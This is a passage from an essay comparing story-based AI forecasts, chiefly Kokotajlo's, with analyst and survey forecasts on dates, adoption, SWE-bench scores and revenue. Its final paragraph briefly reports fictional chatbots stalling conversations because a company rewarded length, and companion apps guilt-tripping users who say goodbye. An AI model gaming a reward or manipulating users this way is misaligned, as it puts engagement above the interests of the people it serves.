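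The fairest comparison is therefore between forecasts that looked about equally far ahead. Kokotajlo's story covered five years, Li and Ng's forecast five, Ovum's about five and Gartner's four. On dates, Kokotajlo clearly did best. He had one large advantage over Ovum, because GPT-3, which could already write fluent text, had come out the year before he wrote, and he could ask what people would do with it next. He told Collier that he worked this way and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". But Li and Ng also had a working technology to extrapolate from, and they were much further off.

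But this comparison depends on which predictions people remember. They remember the claim about half of searches because it was wrong and marketers kept repeating it, and they remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because it was right. Counting Gartner's forgotten successes and the forgotten scenarios of 2021 would narrow the gap. The State of AI Report avoids this problem by keeping every prediction, but its predictions are self-graded and cover AI in general.

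The two methods also forecast different things. Analysts mostly predicted how many people would use something, which is also what the stories predicted worst. Kurzweil's claim that people would dictate most of their text by 2009 still hasn't come true in 2026, which gives it a stretch of more than 2.7. The European scenario in which the Digital Me replaces the phone by 2010 has a stretch of more than 2.8. The stretches for analysts' and executives' forecasts of use range from more than 2.4 to more than 3.6. On this evidence, the stories that predicted mass adoption were no less accurate than the analysts' and executives' forecasts.

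Only one comparison tests a story and a set of numerical forecasts against the same measure over roughly the same period, and it concerns software engineering rather than errands. The measure is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published code. *AI 2027* had the best score reaching 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which forecasters expected 88 percent by the end of the year. The actual figure was 81 percent, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Both the scenario and the survey underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* had OpenAI at $18 billion a year instead of about $20 billion, and the survey's forecast for the leading companies combined was too low by about half. Neither format was clearly more accurate on these measures.

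Among these forecasts, scenes from stories were often easier to check than numbers. Anyone can see whether a phone screens calls, but nobody measured agent sales or browsing without a screen. People can also easily repeat a number without its conditions. The "half of searches" forecast, for example, was repeated without mentioning that it included image searches and applied to one country. A film is harder to distort because anyone can watch it again.

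Kokotajlo's story correctly predicted the assistants of 2026 but not how developers would build them. In the story, companies train language models to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, reach the level of human experts in 2025, and use the same technique to build the assistants. Meta did build a strong *Diplomacy* player in 2022, but the assistants didn't come from it. Developers built them by training models on mathematics, code and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that his version was "totally wrong".

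He defends plots for a different reason. Writing one forces the author to answer questions that would never come up in a list of probabilities. He thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and what their makers would do about it, only when his story reached 2026. His chatbots of 2024 also stall to make conversations longer because a company has rewarded them for length, and the company notices and quickly fixes it. In 2025, companion apps did much the same thing by making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. None of the numbers that Li, Ng and Gartner forecast could have shown such behavior.
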